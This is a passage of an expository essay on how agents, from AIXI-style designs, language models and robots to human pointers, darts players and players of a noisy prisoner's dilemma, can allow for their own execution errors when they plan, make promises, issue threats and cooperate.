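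Wyeth argues that keeping the two sets of beliefs apart matters less than it seems. If the lists are rich enough, Self-AIXI can learn that radiation tends to follow odd behaviour, and an agent with a single list can learn that its behaviour and the world are unconnected. The designs then differ mainly in what the agent finds plausible at the start.

Meulemans and colleagues require a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that the agent must give every possible history a positive probability. It can do this by giving some weight to a universe in which everything happens at random. If that weight starts at one in a million and there are two possible acts at each step, each act that the agent's main theory predicted with certainty roughly halves it. After ten such acts, the weight is about one in a billion. The agent therefore always has some doubt about its next act, but after a long run without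 errors the doubt is far too small to matter in practice.

They prove that if the true universe is on the list, the agent's predictions of its own acts and of the world converge to the truth. How the agent uses its predictions of its own acts depends on how it plans. The *embedded best response* finds the best plan for the whole future and ignores those predictions. A *one-step planner* chooses the next act and predicts the rest, as Self-AIXI does. A *k-step planner* chooses the next k acts and predicts what comes after them.

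Meulemans and colleagues don't add execution errors to their agents' actions, but we can apply these methods to the earlier example of a fifty-move plan that yields 100 if every move goes right. The player makes an error on one move in a thousand, and she can take a guaranteed 96 instead. Suppose each agent has learned this error rate exactly.

| How the agent plans | Value it gives the plan |
|---|---|
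| Chooses all fifty moves | 100 |
| Chooses ten moves and predicts forty | 96.1 |
| Chooses one move and predicts forty-nine | 95.2 |
| Correct value | 95.1 |

Only the one-step planner takes the sure 96. Any agent that chooses ten or more moves ahead prefers the plan, because it assumes that it will carry out those moves perfectly. Planning further ahead is normally an advantage, but here it makes the agent overconfident. The agent that chooses all fifty moves is the strangest case, because it could correctly report a 95.1 per cent chance of finishing the plan and still turn down the 96.

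### Self-reflective AIXI and corrupted acts

Wyeth designed the self-reflective AIXI agent with such cases in mind. It uses a single model of its actions and observations, with a reflective oracle so that the model can represent the agent's own behaviour. Wyeth made the agent plan only one step ahead because planning this way doesn't assume that it will control all its later actions.

He represents interference by a *corruption function*, which takes the history and the act the agent selected and returns the act that takes place. In what he calls out-of-control situations, the result doesn't depend on what the agent selected, so no choice is better than another. In noisy situations, there is a small, fixed chance that one of the other acts replaces the selected one. The agent then does best to select the act it wants, and self-reflective AIXI does so. It can also learn to tell these situations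 apart. A robot of this kind would learn to expect broken pipes in the radioactive room and would stay out.

The agent also learns the correct value of each act if every act has some fixed chance of happening whatever the agent selects. Wyeth admits that this assumption implicitly builds in exploration.

The agent can't cope with interference that reliably turns one act into another. Suppose a wiring fault swaps the robot's left and right turns. When its goal is to go left, it selects left and goes right every time, whereas hardened AIXI would learn to select right. Wyeth finds this acceptable because a decision theory should identify the act we want, given that we have control. That seems a fair defence of the theory, but the robot's owner would still prefer an agent that learned to correct for the fault.

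Wyeth also considers an agent that reads its own source code. It would presumably become certain of its decisions, and such certainty leads to the five-and-ten problem. Self-reflective AIXI gives every finite history a positive probability, so it never has to divide by zero. But its probabilities for some acts could become extremely small, and Wyeth leaves open what would happen then.

He proposed a theorem that an agent's choices are nearly optimal if it gives a high enough probability to the hypothesis that it is following its actual policy in the true environment. He later added a note saying that the proof fails because the agent can undervalue actions it never takes, and that he doesn't think the theorem is true as stated.

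Suppose, for example, that the swimmer is 99.9 per cent certain that she is following her actual policy, which is to stay on the shore. When she imagines jumping, she has to set that hypothesis aside, because it rules out jumping. Her expectations about how she would behave after jumping then depend entirely on the hypotheses that share the remaining 0.1 per cent. If those predict that she will sink, she stays on the shore.

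### Expecting to play badly

Similar excessive caution can arise in a program that has learned to act by predicting others. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) call this *predictor-policy incoherence* in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*. You can turn a program that predicts chess games into a chess player by having it predict the move a winner would make next and then playing that move. But its predictions assume that later moves will be as good as those in its training data, even though it will choose them itself.

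They illustrate this with a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win. A heart on the first turn wins half the time, whatever follows, and any other sequence loses. Suppose that a program learns from players who choose at random. Only a quarter of those who start with a diamond go on to win, compared with half of those who start with a heart. Among the winners, the share who started with a diamond is therefore

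0.25 / (0.25 + 0.5) = 1/3.

If we prompt the program to play like a winner, it starts with a diamond only a third of the time. But whenever it does, it then chooses two more diamonds and wins. Its prediction is accurate for the players it learned from but not for its own play.

Training the program on its own games corrects this. It now always wins after a diamond and wins half the time after a heart, so each round of training doubles the odds of a diamond on the first turn. The probability goes from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. Douglas and colleagues prove that in games with a finite number of steps, repeating this training leads to an optimal policy in the limit if the program initially gives every act some chance.

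They also trained a small model on all 255,168 possible games of noughts and crosses, then asked it to play like a winner against an opponent who moved at random. When the model went first, its average score was 0.71, counting a win as 1 and a draw as 0.5. After two rounds of training on its own games, this rose to 0.83. Their measure of incoherence fell from 4.48 to 4.05, then rose to 4.63. This doesn't contradict their theory, which predicts only that incoherence disappears in the limit. But the experiment gives stronger evidence that the model's play improved than that it stopped underestimating itself.

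If the program really does slip, some of its caution is justified, and training on its own games can preserve the justified part. Suppose it picks the wrong card with probability e on each of the last two turns. After starting with a diamond, it wins with probability (1 − e)², so each round multiplies the odds of starting with a diamond by 2(1 − e)². For e = 0.1 this factor is 1.62, and the program still learns to start with a diamond. For e = 0.3 the factor is 0.98, and the program slowly learns to start with a heart, which is correct because three diamonds succeed only 49 per cent of the time.

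Douglas and colleagues discuss a related error, identified by other researchers, in which a program treats its own acts as evidence of things it never observed. Suppose it learns from the records of a trader who buys only when she knows the price will rise. The program can't see what she knew, so it buys at random. It then predicts a profit, because every purchase in the records made one. But her purchases were good evidence of a rise only because she knew about it, so the program shouldn't infer one from its own purchases. Training on its own results helps here too, because some of its purchases lose money.

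### How often language models slip

In the running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues, the language models were much more accurate when they only looked up the words' values or only added them than when they did both together. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones.

In another test, the researchers gave the models many words at once and measured the longest list each could add up correctly at least 80 per cent of the time. Without written-out reasoning, even the largest models tested this way managed at most about six words. Models trained to reason at length did far better. Among the leading models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If errors were independent and equally likely at every step, those lengths would correspond to error rates of about one in 540 steps, one in 1,900 and one in 9,800.

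But because of the self-conditioning effect, errors aren't independent in models that answer without such reasoning. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is because language models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a record full of wrong answers is most likely to continue with another. Even models with more than 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfect at turn 100 when their record contained no errors, got worse as the researchers put more errors into it.

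An agent like Self-AIXI also predicts from its past errors that it will probably err again, and it uses this prediction to choose a safer action. A language model that answers directly produces its answer from the prediction itself, so a record that suggests an error-prone author makes the model more error-prone. Asking the models to check their answers didn't completely solve this problem. Removing earlier turns from the record reduced it, but also removed the evidence a model would need to estimate its own error rate.

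Even with a complete record, an agent whose errors make further errors more likely can easily misjudge its chance of exact execution. Suppose it errs at one step in a hundred until its first error, and at one step in ten after that. Over many runs of a hundred steps, it makes about 4.3 errors per run. If it treats this as a constant, independent error rate of 4.3 per cent, it will estimate its chance of completing a run without error at about 1 per cent. Its real chance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, because most of the errors it counted came after the first error in a run.

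## How should a policy be chosen if it will be carried out with errors?

An agent that has learned its error rate can use it to choose a policy that still works when it slips. Let V(π) be the expected value of a policy π if the agent carries it out exactly, which we can call its *intended value*. Its *executed value*, V_e(π), is the expected value of doing the following at every step:

with probability 1 − e, do what π prescribes

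with probability e, do an act picked at random.

An agent with this error rate gets V_e(π), so it should choose the policy with the highest V_e, even if another policy has a higher V.

For a single choice, the two values always agree about which act is best. If u(a) is the payoff of act a, and ū is the average payoff of all the available acts, an agent that intends a can expect

(1 − e) × u(a) + e × ū.

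The second term is the same whatever the agent intends. Over several steps the rankings can differ, because the agent's earlier choices determine where it is when it makes an error, and errors do more harm in some places than in others.

### Walking along a cliff

In a well-known example from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, an agent has to cross a grid of 4 rows and 12 columns, from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. The ten squares between these corners are a cliff. According to Packt's *Cliff walking example of on-policy and off-policy of TD control*, the agent loses 1 point for each step and 100 points for stepping off the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. The shortest route goes up one square, along the edge and down again, and takes 13 steps. Crossing one row higher takes 15 steps, and crossing along the top row takes 17.

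The agent also explores. *LEARN_CW*, the code Weatherwax (2007) wrote to reproduce the example, uses an exploration rate of 0.1. One step in ten is therefore random, and a quarter of the random steps go down. On each square along the edge, the agent has a 2.5 per cent chance of stepping off, so it loses 2.5 points on average. Over ten such squares it loses 25 points, whereas crossing one row higher adds only two steps. If the agent always returns to its route after a stray step, its average scores are roughly as follows.

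| Route | Intended value | Executed value (e = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Along the edge | −13 | −52 |
| One row higher | −15 | −21 |
| Along the top | −17 | −22 |

The best route in the first column is the worst in the second. Keeping as far from the cliff as possible gains the agent nothing over staying one row up from the edge, where it would already have to slip twice in quick succession to fall. The route along the edge is best only if the error rate is below about 0.8 per cent.

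Sutton and Barto use the example to compare two learning methods, Q-learning and SARSA. Both estimate the value of a move by adding its immediate reward to the value of the square it leads to. According to *Temporal Difference Learning*, an online tutorial, Q-learning values that square by assuming the agent will do the best act there, while SARSA averages over what the agent really does, including its random moves. Q-learning therefore estimates intended values. The agent learns to "hug the cliff", as lecture slides by the computer scientist Peter Stone put it, and keeps falling off while it explores. SARSA estimates executed values, and the agent learns to keep away from the edge. Zhong ran both methods in *Comparison of Q-learning and SARSA Reinforcement Learning Models on Cliff Walking Problem* and also found that SARSA took a safer, longer route.

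The better method depends on whether the random moves will continue. If designers plan to switch exploration off after training, the agent will follow its policy exactly, and the route along the edge is best. Q-learning finds that route even while the agent is exploring, as long as the agent keeps trying every move in every square. SARSA's estimates approach the same values only if the exploration fades. But if the random moves come from a loose wire that nobody can fix, SARSA's estimates are the right ones.

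### Planning for a trembling hand

If a robot already knows how likely each error is, it can work out a good policy beforehand and avoid the expense of learning by repeatedly falling off a cliff. Yu and colleagues do this by treating each intended command as a probability distribution over the commands the robot might actually issue.

Take their example of a robot that has three possible commands and issues the wrong one a tenth of the time. Suppose that the commands lead to states s1, s2 and s3, and let W(s) be the robot's best chance of reaching its goal from state s. Intending the first command then gives it a chance of

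0.9 × W(s1) + 0.04 × W(s2) + 0.06 × W(s3).

If W(s1) is 0.95 and W is 0 for the other two states, this comes to 0.855. Another command might lead to a state where W is 0.9 if carried out correctly, and to states where W is 0.8 if the robot slips. That command's chance of success is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.89, so the robot should choose it.

Replacing every command in this way produces a *Markov decision process*, a standard model in which each action can lead to several next states with known probabilities. Standard algorithms can then find the best strategy. Yu and colleagues prove that a strategy is optimal in this model exactly when it is optimal for the robot with the trembling hand, so no other strategy gives the robot a better chance of reaching its goal, though that chance may still be poor. The proof assumes that the error probabilities are known and depend only on the current state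 and the intended command. If a robot makes more errors on some days than on others, the model's state would have to include the kind of day.

Yu and colleagues also consider a robot that shares its workspace with a person who may move things around. They assume that after each command the robot issues, intended or not, the person will respond in the way that most reduces the robot's chance of success, rather than assigning probabilities to the person's actions. The robot picks the command with the best chance of success under that assumption.

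Yu and colleagues tested this on a simulated robot that builds an arch from up to six blocks. In one five-block example, the robot means to put a blue block in the second position but puts it in the third. The person then puts a red block in the second position, where it doesn't belong. The robot removes the red block and eventually finishes the arch. When the person could intervene at most three times, the model had 1,724 states and the program took about 46 seconds to compute the strategy on a laptop. With eight interventions, it had 3,879 states and took 347 seconds, so the method is fast enough for small problems. They don't report how often the robot finished the arch, or how much worse it would have done with a plan that ignored its errors.

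A robot can be very likely to succeed even if it is unlikely to execute its policy exactly. If it errs on one placement in ten, it has only a 59 per cent chance of placing five blocks without an error. But if it can always pick up a misplaced block and try again, it will eventually finish the arch. A policy with a high executed value often keeps the agent in states where it can undo an error. Yu and colleagues assume that the robot never errs when it intends to do nothing, so it could be certain of executing a policy exactly only if that policy were always to do nothing.

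### Policies for people who misread their situation

So far the agent's error rate has been fixed, but a policy can also affect how often the agent errs. Suppose that a warehouse worker packs two similar products and mistakes one for the other 20 per cent of the time. Packing each product in its ideal box is worth 10, and using the other product's box is worth nothing. A medium box is worth 9 for either product. The policy of using the ideal boxes has an intended value of 10 but an executed value of 8. The policy of always using the medium box has an intended and executed value of 9, because the worker uses the same box even after confusing the products.

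Gopalakrishnan, Verma and Kambhampati (2021), in *Computing Policies That Account For The Effects Of Human Agent Uncertainty*, build a general method on this idea. They first measure how often people mistake each situation for each of the others. The probability that a person does act a in a situation s is then

P(doesn't stop to look again) × the sum, over every situation s′ in which the policy prescribes a, of P(takes s for s′).

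The model also allows for people who hesitate. Someone who can't tell which of two situations she is in is more likely to stop and check if the policy prescribes a different act for each, and checking takes time. A good policy for people therefore tends to prescribe the same act in situations that look alike.

As with the drifting motor, whether these mistakes count as execution errors depends on how the policy is described. If the policy specifies what to do when a product *looks* like the small one, the confused worker carries it out exactly, but her employer loses just as much.

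Finding the best policy of this kind is hard because even a grid of 25 squares with four moves in each has about 10^15 policies. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues tried a simple search that starts from a random policy and repeatedly makes whichever single change helps most. With ten starts, it found the best policy, or one almost as good, in every test on the 25-square grid. On grids of 100 squares, its policies had values of at least 91 per cent of an upper limit on the best possible value.

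The researchers also tested the idea on people. Sixteen participants first tried to identify colours shown for half a second each, and they often confused two shades of green and two shades of red. Twenty others then moved through a small grid in which each square's colour was the only clue to their position. Each followed two policies, one that was best for someone who never misreads a colour and one that allowed for confusion. The researchers discarded the data from one person who seemed to be guessing. The others lost an average of 1.45 points less per run with the second policy, in a game where reaching the goal was worth 10 (p = 0.0147, one-sided). Each person contributed several runs, so the evidence is probably a little weaker than the p-value suggests. The researchers also chose colours that people would confuse, so the benefit could be much smaller in everyday work.

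### Aiming with an unsteady hand

People often seem to allow for their own errors without anyone computing a policy for them. Julia Trommershäuser, Laurence Maloney and Michael Landy tested this by asking people to point quickly at a touch screen that showed a green circle partly overlapping a red one. *Testing Whether Humans Have an Accurate Model of Their Own Motor Uncertainty* (Zhang, Daw and Maloney, 2013) describes the experiment. People gained 100 points for touching the green circle and lost 100 or 500 for touching the red one. Each circle had a radius of about 9 mm, and the touches typically had a standard deviation of about 4 mm around the point of aim.

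Someone with perfect aim would score the same 100 points anywhere inside the green circle and outside the red one. Someone with an unsteady hand should aim for one particular spot in that area, which lies off the centre of the green circle, on the side away from the red, and moves further away as the penalty rises. The subjects shifted their aim in this way. Each scored between 92.0 and 106.9 per cent of what the best aim would have earned on average, with luck accounting for the figures above 100 per cent.

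Other experiments support the same conclusion. Dean, Wu and Maloney (2007), in *Trading off speed and accuracy in rapid, goal-directed movements*, paid people for hitting a target whose value fell over time, so moving faster made a hit worth more but a miss more likely. The researchers couldn't distinguish the performance of 13 of the 16 subjects from the best possible. Hudson, Maloney and Landy (2008), in *Optimal Compensation for Temporal Uncertainty in Movement Planning*, found that people also compensated almost optimally for errors in the timing of their movements, including extra errors that the researchers added.

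Zhang and colleagues show that people could do well in the pointing experiment without knowing their own error distributions. They simulated a subject who knows how widely her touches spread but thinks they are spread evenly over a disc, when in fact they cluster near its centre. She would still have won 97 per cent of the maximum. They then trained 18 people to hit a target and asked which of two shapes would be easier to hit, a question that depends more directly on what people believe about their errors. Everyone's touches spread further vertically than horizontally, but hardly anyone allowed for this. Eight of the 18 chose the shape with the larger area. The other ten had a better idea of how widely their touches spread, but eight of them chose as if the spread was the same in every direction.

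Practice doesn't always help people choose better plans, either, even when they get better at executing them. In *Sub-optimality in motor planning is retained throughout 9 days practice*, Ota, Shinya and Kudo (2016) gave people 2,250 attempts at a timing task over nine days. The participants' timing became more consistent and their scores rose, but those who had been taking too much or too little risk continued to do so.

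In darts, the best place to aim depends on the player's accuracy. The most valuable target is the treble 20, a narrow strip worth 60 points, and most players aim for it. Tibshirani, Price and Taylor, in *A Statistician Plays Darts*, show that many of them shouldn't. The 20 lies between the 1 and the 5, while the 19 lies between the 3 and the 7. Suppose that a player hits the treble she aims at 10 per cent of the time, the ordinary part of the same number 40 per cent of the time, and each neighbouring number 25 per cent of the time. Her average scores are

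treble 20: 0.1 × 60 + 0.4 × 20 + 0.25 × (1 + 5) = 15.5

treble 19: 0.1 × 57 + 0.4 × 19 + 0.25 × (3 + 7) = 15.8.

A perfect player would lose 3 points by aiming at the treble 19, but this player gains 0.3. Here errors can change which act is best even for a single throw, because a miss usually lands close to where the player aimed. In the single choice at the start of this section, an error was equally likely to lead to any act, whatever the agent intended.

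The Conversation reports figures for darts players from a related article by Tibshirani. Players accurate to within 5 mm should aim at the treble 20, those accurate to within 25 mm at the treble 19, and those accurate only to within 60 mm a little below and to the left of the centre of the board. A poor player who aims at the treble 20 averages 10.2 points a throw, less than the 12.8 she would get by throwing at random.

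A separate study covered by The Register (2007) found a similar path. As a player gets less accurate, the best target moves slightly upwards from the treble 20, then jumps across the board to the treble 19 and curves round towards the bull. Near the jump, a player who slightly misjudges her accuracy can aim at the wrong part of the board, but she loses little because her average score would be almost the same for either target.

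To use this advice, players need to know their own accuracy. Tibshirani and colleagues estimate it from the scores of about 50 throws and produce a map of the board that shows how good each point is to aim at. Their basic model assumes that darts spread equally in all directions. Füllgraf and Gemmer (2024), in *Maximum Expected Reward Lines If Non Specialist (for darts)*, allow the horizontal and vertical spread to differ, which they consider more realistic. *An Empirical Bayes Approach for Estimating Skill Models for Professional Darts Players* (2023) reports that professionals' accuracy varies considerably with the part of the board they aim at, so they may need an even more detailed model.

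### When errors can be ignored

An agent doesn't always need to work out executed values. Suppose that every policy it is considering takes the same number of steps, and that it has the same probability d of making at least one error whichever it chooses. Let R be the difference between the best and worst possible results. The policy with the highest intended value is then sure to have the highest executed value too, if its lead over every other policy is more than

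d × R / (1 − d).

With ten steps and a one-in-a-thousand chance of error at each, d is about 0.01. If results range from 0 to 100, the agent can ignore its errors whenever one policy leads by more than about 1 point. When the worst result is a disaster, R is very large, so one policy must lead by much more before the agent can ignore its errors.

Engineers who design control systems often deal with a case in which even large errors make no difference to the best policy. Suppose that a boat is x metres to the right of its course. The helmsman tries to shift it by u metres, where a negative u means left, and it ends up at x + u + w. The error w averages zero and has variance σ², whatever u is. The cost is the square of the boat's final distance from its course, plus r times the square of the shift, since steering takes effort. The expected cost is

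(x + u)² + r × u² + σ².

The helmsman can't affect the last term, so his best choice is u = −x/(1 + r) however large the errors are. If the boat is 10 metres off course and r is 1, he should try to shift it 5 metres to the left. The terms then add up to 50 if he steers perfectly, and to 59 on average if his errors have a standard deviation of 3 metres.

The same is true over many steps if each new position is a weighted sum of the old position, the steering and the error, and all the costs are squares. If we work backwards from the last step, we find that the expected future cost is always a constant plus a multiple of the square of the boat's position, and that the errors affect only the constant. The helmsman can therefore choose his policy as if he were certain to carry it out exactly, which engineers call *certainty equivalence*.

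A helmsman who makes random steering errors has to keep checking where the boat is. If there is no penalty for steering and he corrects the boat's course at every step, he is off course only by his latest error. Following a list of manoeuvres written in advance, without looking, would work just as well if his steering were perfect. With independent errors, though, the list would typically leave him ten times as far off course after a hundred steps as correcting at every step would.

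Certainty equivalence fails if the size of the errors depends on what the agent tries to do. If the standard deviation of the helmsman's error is half the size of the shift he attempts, the expected cost gains a term of 0.25 × u², and he should aim to move only about 4.4 metres. Errors in people's movements are partly of this kind. *Human decision making anticipates future performance in motor learning* cites evidence that people plan eye and arm movements to limit the effects of noise that depends on the motor command.

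It also fails if the loss isn't quadratic. Suppose rocks lie 3 metres to the left of the boat's course, and the helmsman's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 metres. If he aims for the course, he has about a 16 per cent chance of hitting the rocks. If he aims 3 metres to the right of it, the chance falls to about 2 per cent.

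## What do execution errors do to threats, promises and cooperation?

An agent that sometimes makes execution errors has to work out what it can honestly promise, because someone else will plan around the promise. A helmsman, by contrast, can allow for his steering errors without telling anyone.

*Commitment Semantics for Sequential Decision Making Under Reward Uncertainty* (Durfee and Singh, 2015) gives the example of a robot that works next to a human user. A gate blocks the user's shortest path, and the robot can open it with a switch that works 70 per cent of the time. The robot can't promise that the gate will open, but it can promise at least a certain chance that the gate will open by a certain time. Durfee and Singh call this a probabilistic commitment. We call it a promise here, because "commitment" has so far meant a policy the agent has settled on. The robot keeps its promise if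 it follows a policy that had at least the promised chance of success when it made the promise. If it promised a 0.7 chance and flicked the switch once, it kept its promise even if the gate stayed shut. With time for two tries, it could have promised 1 − 0.3² = 0.91.

Zhang, Durfee and colleagues (2016), in *Commitment Semantics for Sequential Decision Making under Reward Uncertainty*, write the condition as

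P(promised result at time t | policy, starting state) ≥ ρ,

where ρ is the promised probability. The starting state matters because luck can make the original figure unattainable. If the robot promised 0.91 and its first try fails, nothing it does now has more than a 0.7 chance of opening the gate. Zhang, Singh and Durfee (2017), in *Minimizing Maximum Regret in Commitment Constrained Sequential Decision Making*, give a similar example to show that an agent can't always find a new plan with the promised chance of success. But the robot still has to try again. A policy of giving up after one failure would only ever have had a 0.7 chance, so it would never have satisfied the promise.

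Durfee and Singh judge agents by their acts because agents control their acts but not the outcomes. An agent that makes execution errors doesn't fully control its acts either. Suppose the robot walks past the switch by mistake one time in ten. Walking past gives the gate no chance of opening, so if we judge the robot by what it did, it has broken its promise.

It seems better to treat the robot's act as the command it gives itself, so that missing the switch is another way for the command to fail. Each try then works with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. The robot can promise a 0.63 chance of success with one try and 1 − 0.37², or about 0.86, with two. It can still be at fault for carelessness. If it could avoid missing the switch by stopping to look for it, then whether to look is part of its policy, and a robot that promised a 0.7 chance but didn't look has broken its promise.

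The user needs the right figure to decide whether to rely on the robot. Suppose that waiting at the gate lowers her utility by 2 and an open gate raises it by 3. She should wait only if the gate has more than a two-thirds chance of opening. If the robot ignores its slips and promises a 0.7 chance when the true chance is 0.63, she waits and loses 0.11 on average. She would need to watch roughly 300 attempts to tell the two rates apart with any confidence, so in practice she depends on the robot having an accurate estimate of its own error rate.

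The robot may not know its slip rate. Durfee and Singh leave open what a promise requires of an agent that discovers, while keeping it, that its actions don't work as expected. Zhang, Singh and Durfee later proposed that the agent's policy must have the promised chance of success in every environment the agent might be in. Suppose the slip rate is either zero or 20 per cent, and the robot thinks these equally likely. Two tries open the gate with probability 0.91 at the zero rate and about 0.81 at the higher one. The average is 0.86, but under the stricter rule the robot may promise only 0.81. The lower figure is more useful to someone who will rely on the same robot every day, because the two possible rates won't average out over time.

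### Threats that fail and threats that go off by accident

Suppose that an agent threatens to punish someone for crossing a line. Crossing is worth T to the other side, and the punishment costs it P. If the other side crosses, the agent fails to punish with probability e. If the other side stays put, the agent punishes it by accident with probability h. The other side can then expect

crossing: T − (1 − e) × P

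staying put: −h × P.

So the threat deters only if

(1 − e − h) × P > T.

If the agent never erred, its threat would work whenever the punishment (P) cost the other side more than it gained by crossing the line (T). Failing to punish a crossing and punishing by accident when there was none weaken the threat equally, because both reduce how much crossing raises the risk of punishment. Suppose P is 10, T is 8 and the agent fails to punish 10 per cent of crossings. If it also punishes by accident 5 per cent of the time, crossing raises the other side's expected loss from punishment by 8.5, and the threat works. If it punishes by accident 15 per cent of the time, crossing raises that loss by only 7.5, and the other side does better by crossing.

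The two errors don't harm the agent equally, though. When a threat works, the other side usually behaves well, so the agent has few chances to fail to punish and many chances to punish by accident.

The other side makes errors too. Suppose it does the opposite of what it intends with probability s. This brings its two expected payoffs closer together but doesn't change which is higher, as long as s is below one half, so the threat deters in the same cases as before. But the agent now also has to punish accidental crossings. When the threat works, the agent punishes with probability

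(1 − s) × h + s × (1 − e).

With s at 0.02, e at 0.1 and h at 0.05, this is 0.067. If the agent loses 20 each time it punishes, it loses 1.34 per occasion on average from a successful threat. An agent that made no errors would still lose 0.40, all from punishing the other side's slips. The threat reduces crossings from 98 per cent of occasions to 2 per cent, so the error-prone agent should make it only if it would lose more than about 1.40 from each crossing.

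The economist Thomas Schelling (1980) discusses threats that are carried out by accident in *The Strategy of Conflict*. A watchdog may bite people who aren't trespassing, and a fiercer dog may bite more of them. Suppose trespassing adds 4 to a person's payoff, a bite subtracts 10, and the dog is one-twentieth as likely to bite a visitor as a trespasser. The dog deters trespassers if it would bite at least about 42 per cent of them. A dog that bites 43 per cent of trespassers bites about 2 per cent of visitors, while one that bites every trespasser bites 5 per cent. Schelling concludes that the best threat of this kind is only just strong enough to work.

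In another of his examples, a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver. The driver accelerates and threatens to kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. They may crash before the hitchhiker can understand the threat and comply. The risk of such an early crash is bad for both of them, but it doesn't weaken the threat as a badly trained dog does. The hitchhiker faces that risk whatever he decides, so it gives him no reason to keep the gun.

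### When errors make a threat believable

The errors discussed so far only weaken threats, but Schelling describes threats that depend on errors. A government may not want to start an all-out war over a minor attack, and if its opponent knows this, a simple threat of war won't be believable. But a crisis makes war more likely to start through a false alarm, a mechanical failure or somebody's panic, and the government can threaten to create that risk. Schelling calls this a threat that leaves something to chance. It can deter the opponent even if the opponent is sure that the government would never choose war.

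In the model above, let q be the chance of accidental war if the opponent attacks and h the chance if it doesn't. The threat deters if

(q − h) × P > T.

Suppose an opponent would gain 20 from an attack and lose 1,000 in a war, and attacking raises the risk of war from 1 to 5 per cent. The attack then adds 40 to the opponent's expected loss, which is more than the gain of 20, so the threat works. A high risk of accidental war wouldn't deter anyone if it were equally high in peacetime.

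The government's policy here is to stay out of an all-out war, so starting one would be an execution error. If everyone knew the government would carry out its policy exactly, an attack wouldn't raise the risk of the government starting a war, and this part of the threat would disappear. An agent can therefore lose part of a threat by being perfectly reliable, or by convincing others that it is.

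But this is a dangerous way to gain an advantage, because a government has to actually make the situation harder to control, and it then runs the same risk as its opponent. Schelling points out that it can't simply announce that yesterday it was 2 per cent ready for all-out war and today it is 7 per cent ready. If the opponent attacks and no war follows, that doesn't show the risk was small, any more than surviving one turn of Russian roulette shows the game is safe.

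### How one slip starts a feud

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player can punish the other's last defection by defecting in the next round. Suppose each player gets 3 points per round if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Tit-for-tat, which Anatol Rapoport entered in a computer tournament run by Robert Axelrod, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Two players who follow it without error cooperate forever and average 3 points per round.

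*Is it Accidental or Intentional?* (Au and Nau, 2006) studies a noisy version of the game, in which a player sometimes defects when she meant to cooperate, or the reverse. Suppose Ruth and Sam have been cooperating, and Ruth defects by accident in round 10. The table shows what happens next under tit-for-tat and under a *contrite* version, in which a player who defected by mistake accepts the punishment without retaliating.

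| Round | Tit-for-tat | Contrite tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ruth defects, Sam cooperates | Ruth defects, Sam cooperates |
| 11 | Ruth cooperates, Sam defects | Ruth cooperates, Sam defects |
| 12 | Ruth defects, Sam cooperates | Both cooperate |
| 13 | Ruth cooperates, Sam defects | Both cooperate |

Under ordinary tit-for-tat, the two players take turns defecting after a slip until one of them slips again. Half of these later slips restore cooperation and the other half lead to mutual defection. If each player has a small chance e of slipping in any round, the rates are as follows.

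- Mutual cooperation turns into a feud with probability 2e per round, because either player can slip.
- A feud turns into mutual cooperation with probability e, and into mutual defection with probability e.
- Mutual defection turns into a feud with probability 2e.

In the long run, the players must enter each state as often as they leave it. They therefore spend a quarter of their time in mutual cooperation, a quarter in mutual defection and half in feuds, where they average 2.5. Their overall average is

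¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25,

which they could also get by tossing coins. The error rate doesn't appear in the result. If each slips once in a hundred rounds, the first feud starts after about 50 rounds on average, and if each slips once in a million, it starts after about 500,000, but the long-run average is 2.25 either way. Only an error rate of exactly zero gives 3. For a game of ten rounds, players who slip once in a million rounds can safely ignore this, but over an endless game "almost certain" and "certain" lead to very different results.

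### Generosity and contrition

*Generous* tit-for-tat, which Per Molander and later Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied, sometimes forgives a defection. The threat model shows how much a player can forgive. If Ruth defects once on purpose and then cooperates again, she gains 2 immediately, because she gets 5 instead of 3. If Sam punishes her in the next round, she loses 3. So T is 2 and P is 3. If Sam forgives a defection with probability g and neither player slips, his threat works only if

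(1 − g) × 3 > 2,

which means that g must be less than one-third. If Sam also slips 1 per cent of the time, the limit falls to about 0.32, because he now sometimes cooperates when he meant to punish and defects when he meant to cooperate. The more errors he makes, the less he can afford to forgive on purpose.

Under contrite tit-for-tat, which Robert Boyd analysed in 1989, Sam punishes every unprovoked defection and never has to forgive one. The feud ends because Ruth accepts that she deserved the punishment and doesn't retaliate. Over the two rounds of slip and punishment, each of them gets 5, only 1 less than the 6 they would have got without the slip.

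But contrition works only if Ruth knows she made a mistake. If she believes she cooperated in round 10, Sam's defection in round 11 looks unprovoked, so she retaliates and they are back in a feud. As Reason noted, people often don't notice their own errors. Suppose Ruth and Sam slip equally often, and Ruth misses a fifth of her own slips. When Sam defects for no reason she can see, he is five times as likely to have slipped himself as to be punishing a slip she missed, so there is a one-in-six chance that she started it. If she were certain she always does what she intends, she would put that chance at zero and blame Sam every time. A player who misses some of her own errors probably benefits from being a little generous as well as contrite.

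Contrition doesn't help if Ruth cooperated and Sam misread her move. Neither has made an execution error, so neither has anything to be contrite about, and each thinks the other started the feud.

*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compares generosity and contrition with a third strategy, Pavlov, which changes its move whenever its last payoff was low. If Ruth and Sam both follow Pavlov and Ruth defects by mistake, Sam gets nothing and switches to defection, while Ruth keeps defecting. Each then gets 1, so both switch back to cooperation. When each player slips 1 per cent of the time, the long-run averages are as follows.

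| Both players follow | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 2.25 |
| Pavlov | 2.95 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (forgives 30 per cent) | 2.97 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 2.98 |

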